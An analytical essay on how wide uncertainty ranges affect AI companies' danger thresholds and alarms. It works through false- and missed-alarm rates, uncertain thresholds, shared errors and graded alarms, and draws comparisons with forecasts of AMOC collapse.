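Anterola and colleagues want to apply SaferAI's method of expert estimates and simulation to each stage of a biological attack, but nobody has yet collected the estimates. Their proposed minimum threshold would require a company to act if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift exceeded a level fixed in advance. If that level were 2, the company would act when it saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI had at least doubled an attacker's chance of success. The increase would have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back.

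This threshold would turn failure to rule out danger into a numerical rule, and its result could differ greatly from that of a significance test. If the uncertainty in the novice trial's combined estimate of 1.4 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90th percentile is about 2.1. The trial did not measure an attacker's overall success, so it would not trigger the proposed threshold. But its estimate, which shows no significant benefit at the 95% level, would exceed a limit of 2 at the 90th percentile.

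Safeguards are the easiest part to check. If testers make 100 independent attempts to get restricted help from a protected model and none succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0% to 3.6%. That interval applies only to the methods the testers tried, so an attacker with a new method might do much better. But a company can measure the success rate again next month, which it can't do with the yearly risk of an epidemic.

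## What wide ranges do to the value of a warning

A company can repeat a test of its safeguards, but every result contains some error, and the company has to act on the result it gets. How often it acts wrongly depends on the size of the error and on how far the true value is from the threshold for action.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose a company sounds an alarm when it measures a progress multiplier of 2 or more, and the true multiplier is either 1.5, which is safe to ignore, or 2.5, which is dangerous. The measurement error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a 90% range runs from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by 1.5. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, about 2 with a range of 1.3 to 3, has an error of this size if METR meant it as a 90% range.

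A false alarm requires an error large enough to turn 1.5 into 2. That is an error of at least ln(2/1.5)/0.25, or 1.15 standard deviations, which happens 12% of the time. A missed alarm requires an error that turns 2.5 into less than 2. That is an error of more than 0.89 standard deviations, which happens 19% of the time.

| Error (standard deviation of the logarithm) | False alarms | Missed alarms | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after no alarm |
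|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12% | 19% | 62% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 33% | 37% | 10% |

The last two columns assume that the higher multiplier had a 20% chance before the measurement. Of 1,000 such companies, 200 would have the dangerous multiplier. With the smaller error, 163 of those would get an alarm, and so would 100 of the other 800, so 163 of the 263 alarms would be correct. With the larger error, most alarms would be false, but an alarm would still raise the probability of the dangerous multiplier from 20% to 37%, which could justify a small precaution such as a second measurement.

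Capability tests tend to err in one direction, because a model often fails at something it could do but seldom succeeds at something it can't. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this by taking the most dangerous ability that any test reveals as the estimate, which makes it a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

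1 − e^(−r × d)

where d is the distance past the threshold and r is the sensitivity. If r is 0.2 per point on a capability index, the chance is 63% at five points past the threshold and 95% at fifteen. On an index that rises 15 points a year, those distances correspond to four months and a full year. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests near the current frontier, which track progress steadily, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late a warning can be.

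### How close each case is to its threshold

A wide range does not always make a verdict doubtful. For five of the earlier cases, the table shows the distance between estimate and threshold divided by the error, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The last column is calculated assuming a bell curve and no other information.

| Case | Estimate | Threshold | Distance in standard deviations | Chance that the true value is on the other side |
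|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress at Anthropic (METR, October) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Biological uplift ratio for Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 2 | 0.1 | 46% |
| Added cybercrime, vetted users only | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | 0.8 | 22% |
| Added cybercrime, public access | $43 billion | $1 billion | 2.4 | 1% |
| Mythos Preview against a fivefold threshold | 2.66 | 5 | 3.2 | Under 0.1% |

The cybercrime figures are medians that allow for tenfold uncertainty about AI's effect, so they are lower than Anterola and colleagues' central estimates. The last row allows only for errors in the capability scores.

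The uplift ratio has one of the least secure verdicts, although its range is the narrowest of the five. The verdict on public access is fairly secure despite a very wide range, so more data on it would be wasted. More data would help more with the first two cases, but only up to a point. If the true uplift ratio is 1.97, no affordable trial will show that it is below 2, and the danger at 1.97 is practically the same as at 2.03.

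### An uncertain danger threshold

So far the danger threshold has been a known number, but often the current level is fairly clear and the threshold is uncertain. Suppose experts think danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year, but that the true figure could be four times lower or higher (500 to 8,000 hours). This range is modest compared with the factor of 40 between the horizons that Kokotajlo and Lifland once thought necessary for automated coding.

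If the range runs from a factor k below the median to a factor k above it, and the indicator doubles every D months, the crossing falls in a window of

2 × D × log₂(k) months

A factor of four is two doublings, so the window is four doublings long. It lasts 28 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, as the LEAP experts' forecast implied, and 16 months if it doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates.

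A company that needs six months to respond, even if danger begins at the low end of the range, has to set its alarm at

median / (k × 2^(6/D))

The alarm threshold is the median divided by 7.2 (about 280 hours) if D is seven months, and by 11.3 (about 180 hours) if D is four. Faster progress shortens the window but requires a lower threshold, because the indicator rises further during the six months.

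The drawback is that the alarm will usually come much too early. If danger begins at 2,000 hours, the company will have restricted its models for 20 months beforehand at the slower pace, or 14 at the faster one. If danger begins at the high end, those figures rise to 34 and 22 months, respectively. The next table treats the factor of four as a 90% range and shows how long the early restrictions would last at each level of confidence.

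| Chance of at least six months' lead time | Alarm level if D = 7 | Average lead time if D = 7 | Alarm level if D = 4 | Average lead time if D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,100 hours | 6 months | 710 hours | 6 months |
| 80% | 540 hours | 13 months | 350 hours | 10 months |
| 95% | 280 hours | 20 months | 180 hours | 14 months |
| 99% | 160 hours | 26 months | 100 hours | 17 months |

At the slower pace, raising the chance of a timely warning from 80% to 95% adds about seven months of restrictions on average. That is worthwhile if a late warning does more harm than about 46 months of restrictions. Going from 95% to 99% is worthwhile only if a late warning does more harm than about 145 months of restrictions.

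The doubling time is uncertain too. If a company sets its alarm assuming a doubling time of seven months and the true figure is four, it gets only 3.4 months of warning when danger begins at the low end of the range.

### Calibrated ranges and informative ones

A forecast range that covers every possible outcome is always right, but nobody can plan with it. A 28-month window for when danger will begin can likewise be perfectly calibrated and still be too wide for a company to know which year to have its safeguards ready. A narrow window would let the company choose a year, but only helps if danger does begin within it.

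Statisticians have scoring rules that account for both the width of a range and whether it contains the truth. One common rule for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it, and a lower score is better. A 28-month window that contains the truth scores 28. A six-month window scores 6 if it contains the truth, but 46 if it misses by two months.

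Climate scientists have long argued about this trade-off. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north, may have a tipping point beyond which it collapses. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) puts the most likely date of collapse between 2037 and 2109, with 95% confidence. The originally published range was 2025 to 2095.

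Continuous measurements of the currents began only in 2004, so the forecast relies on sea surface temperatures since 1870. A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, which makes its fluctuations larger and longer-lasting. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found such changes in the temperatures. They fitted a simple equation with a built-in tipping point, assumed that the pressure on the currents rises steadily, and calculated when the present state of the currents would become unstable.

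In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) replaced the equation with a more flexible one that allows either a collapse or a gradual decline. The new equation fitted the data at least as well and predicted no collapse. They then used it to generate artificial temperature records for a system that doesn't tip. Applied to these records, the original method still predicted collapse dates clustered around mid-century.

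They also checked how often the method's 95% range contained the true date. In one artificial test, where that date was 3924, the range almost never contained it, and with an improved version of the code it did so only 45% of the time. The problem was much smaller for values close to the published estimates, so this test alone does not refute the forecast. But the range depended heavily on a constraint Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had placed on one parameter. Without that constraint, the range became 2042 to 2834, or 2042 to 5108 with the improved code.

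Allowing for uncertainty in the temperature records widens the range further, to 2050 to infinity. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), who report this range in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, call it practically uninformative.

The evidence that the currents have lost stability is more robust than the date. *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators* (Ben-Yami, Skiba et al., 2023) estimated the trend in one measure of stability from three sets of temperature records. The three central estimates were within 30% of one another, although a stricter test reduced the area of ocean where the change was statistically significant. Similarly, with the error assumed earlier, METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a less than 1% chance that progress had not sped up at all, but an even chance that its pace had not doubled.

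Stating the range in units of the indicator can also help. Van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change*, put the critical level at 3°C of global warming, with a lower bound of 2.2°C. A government can combine those figures with its own emissions forecast to estimate a date, and revise the date whenever the forecast changes. Stating a danger threshold as 500 to 8,000 hours, rather than as a range of dates, has the same advantage.

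Even a true signal may come too late. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's main example, 50 years of data reveal the increase in fluctuations only from about 60 years before the tipping point. In about the last 20 years, a random disturbance could well cause the collapse before the tipping point is reached. Lohmann (2026) shows in *Predicting tipping points* that if conditions change quickly, the signal may appear only after the point of no return. He also notes that there are no earlier man-made collapses to validate the method against, and would use such signals only as one of several lines of evidence.

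AI forecasters have one advantage over climate scientists, because their indicators change within months and they can soon see whether a trend has continued. But like climate scientists, they have no past catastrophes to learn from. They also lack a physical theory of where the danger threshold should be, and even climate scientists, who have one, could not produce a reliable date from it.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

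Using several indicators reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. If n indicators each have an independent error s and all of them share an error c, the error of their average is

√(c² + s²/n)

The table applies this to the first example, with a total error of 0.5 for each indicator. "Half shared" means that half of each indicator's variance, the square of its standard deviation, comes from the shared error.

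| Indicators | Error of the average | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 28% | 33% |
| Four, independent | 0.25 | 12% | 19% |
| Four, half shared | 0.40 | 23% | 29% |
| Unlimited number, half shared | 0.35 | 21% | 26% |

Four independent indicators halve the error, but if indicators share half their error variance, more than a fifth of harmless cases would still trigger an alarm even with a thousand of them.

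Shared errors are common in the AI cases. Anthropic's capability index has too few hard benchmarks, so refitting it with different samples of its benchmarks cannot show how much it understates the best models' capabilities. The superforecasters of 2022 got four AI questions wrong, probably because of one mistaken belief. In the climate dispute, *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) suggests that the leading climate models overestimate the stability of the currents. If so, averaging their forecasts would preserve the error.

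Agreement between methods is weak evidence unless the methods could have failed independently. In *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024) predicted that the circulation would collapse between 2040 and 2065 and described this as consistent with the existing literature. If the earlier forecasts and this one rely on the same short record, a flaw in that record could bias them all. For AI research, staff surveys, code output and algorithmic efficiency are a better combination, because people's optimism about their own work affects surveys much more than it affects measurements of algorithmic efficiency.

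### Safety margins and graded alarms

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses a toy model that illustrates why a margin matters. In the model, a parameter such as computing power or attack intensity varies randomly. There is no harm until the parameter passes a critical value, at which point the system jumps to a new state and harm can become very large. Suppose the critical value is two standard deviations above the parameter's average, which gives a 2.3% chance of crossing it. If the average is really half a standard deviation closer to the critical value, the chance is 6.7%. If instead the actual spread is one and a half times as wide, the chance is 9.1%.

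Perrier also argues that the chance of extreme harm is effectively the same as the chance of crossing the critical value. That does not follow in the paper's main example, where harm grows with distance past the critical value, so extreme harm requires going far beyond it. But the chance of crossing is still an upper limit on the chance of harm, so the advice to keep the parameter's whole distribution well away from the critical value still holds. Since the model uses no data, a company cannot use it to decide which parameter to watch or how large a margin to leave.

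*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI companies compare either the average estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the company should collect a larger sample. The paper recommends wider margins for models that anyone can download, since a company can't withdraw them later, and suggests a limit halfway to the level of human experts.

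Using the upper end prevents nearly all missed alarms, but it can cause many false ones. In the first example, suppose the company sounds the alarm whenever the upper end of its 90% range exceeds 2. With an error of 0.25, missed alarms fall from 19% to 0.6%, while false alarms rise from 12% to 69%. With an error of 0.5, the false alarm rate is 86%, and the alarm would sound 60% of the time even at a company where AI had not sped up progress at all. The rule works well when measurements are precise, but with very wide ranges the alarm sounds almost all the time.

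Graded alarms can preserve some of a warning's value when ranges are wide. Koessler and colleagues describe industries that use two risk thresholds. Risk above the higher threshold is unacceptable, and companies must reduce risk between the two as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI company whose risk falls between them might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests.

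In the example with an error of 0.5, a company could investigate when the measured multiplier reaches 1.5 and restrict its models when it reaches 3. A dangerous true multiplier of 2.5 would then trigger at least an investigation 85% of the time, and a harmless one of 1.5 would trigger restrictions only 8% of the time. But the dangerous multiplier would trigger immediate restrictions only 36% of the time, so the scheme depends on the investigation being quick and much more accurate than the first measurement.

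### Fixing the rules and choosing what to measure

Using several indicators can make an alarm less reliable if the company chooses which one counts after seeing the readings. Suppose the alarm threshold is a multiplier of 2, the true multiplier is 2.5, and the company has four independent indicators, each with a standard error of 0.5 in the natural log of the multiplier. There is an 80% chance that at least one of them reads below 2. If the company had committed in advance to averaging the four readings on the log scale, it would miss the danger only 19% of the time.

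A rule fixed in advance has to specify the method of measurement as well as the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised an earlier Anthropic threshold, since replaced, for defining a dramatic acceleration quite precisely without saying how the company would measure it. The slope ratio for Mythos Preview changed so much with the choice of breakpoint that a numerical threshold with no agreed method would not have settled whether the model had crossed it.

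However, a fixed rule can become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of training compute, an early criterion for which models regulations should cover, and says that thresholds for audits must be able to change. A company can commit to a rule and still keep it current if it may revise the rule between models but not between seeing a result and acting on it.

A company can also reduce the error itself, starting with the parameter that contributes most to it. Suppose staff report an uplift of 4, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 6, and the exponent that converts uplift into research speed is 0.5, with a range of 0.3 to 0.7. Research is then about twice as fast as it would be without AI, with a combined range of 1.4 to 2.8. Learning the uplift exactly would narrow the combined range to 1.5 to 2.6, while learning the exponent exactly would narrow it to 1.6 to 2.4, about twice as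 large an improvement on a logarithmic scale. Another staff survey is therefore less useful here than an experiment that varies computing power. Conditional forecasts can also help a company choose what to measure by showing which results would change people's minds.

### Do wide ranges justify any decision?

A sceptic may object that if the range runs from harmless to catastrophic, a company can cite the low end to defend continuing, and a campaigner can cite the high end to argue that it should stop. The calculation would then serve only to justify a decision made for other reasons.

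As with biological safeguards, the costs of the two kinds of error determine how probable danger must be to justify a restriction. In the first example, the chance of danger beforehand was 20%. Suppose a needless restriction costs $100 million and a missed danger costs $500 million. Restricting every time then costs $80 million on average, and never restricting costs $100 million. Following an alarm costs $29 million on average if its error is 0.25 and $55 million if its error is 0.5, so even the poor measurement lowers the average cost.

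However, the alarm is worth having only when it should change the company's decision. With an error of 0.5, it should do so if a missed danger is between 1.7 and 8.8 times as bad as a needless restriction. At lower ratios, the company should carry on even after an alarm, and at higher ratios, it should restrict its models even without one. With an error of 0.25, the alarm matters for ratios from 0.6 to 19. A wide range of uncertainty therefore makes the decision depend more on the relative harm of the two mistakes and less on the measurement, but it doesn't make every decision equally reasonable.

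People also disagree about which errors are worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that some would rather tolerate unnecessary audits, while others would rather let some dangerous systems go without proper scrutiny. Stefan Rahmstorf, an ocean physicist, accepted that the uncertainty in the AMOC forecast was still large, but called collapse "a risk that we really want to rule out". Someone who thinks this way will act on a small probability, and a wide range gives them no reason to wait.

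If the possible harm is large enough, though, the same reasoning would justify stopping whenever the range includes that harm, whatever anyone measured. The reply to the sceptic works only if people commit to a cost ratio before they see the estimate, as they should with the threshold. A regulator that published its ratio could still choose a bad one, but outsiders could check whether it had applied the same ratio to every company.
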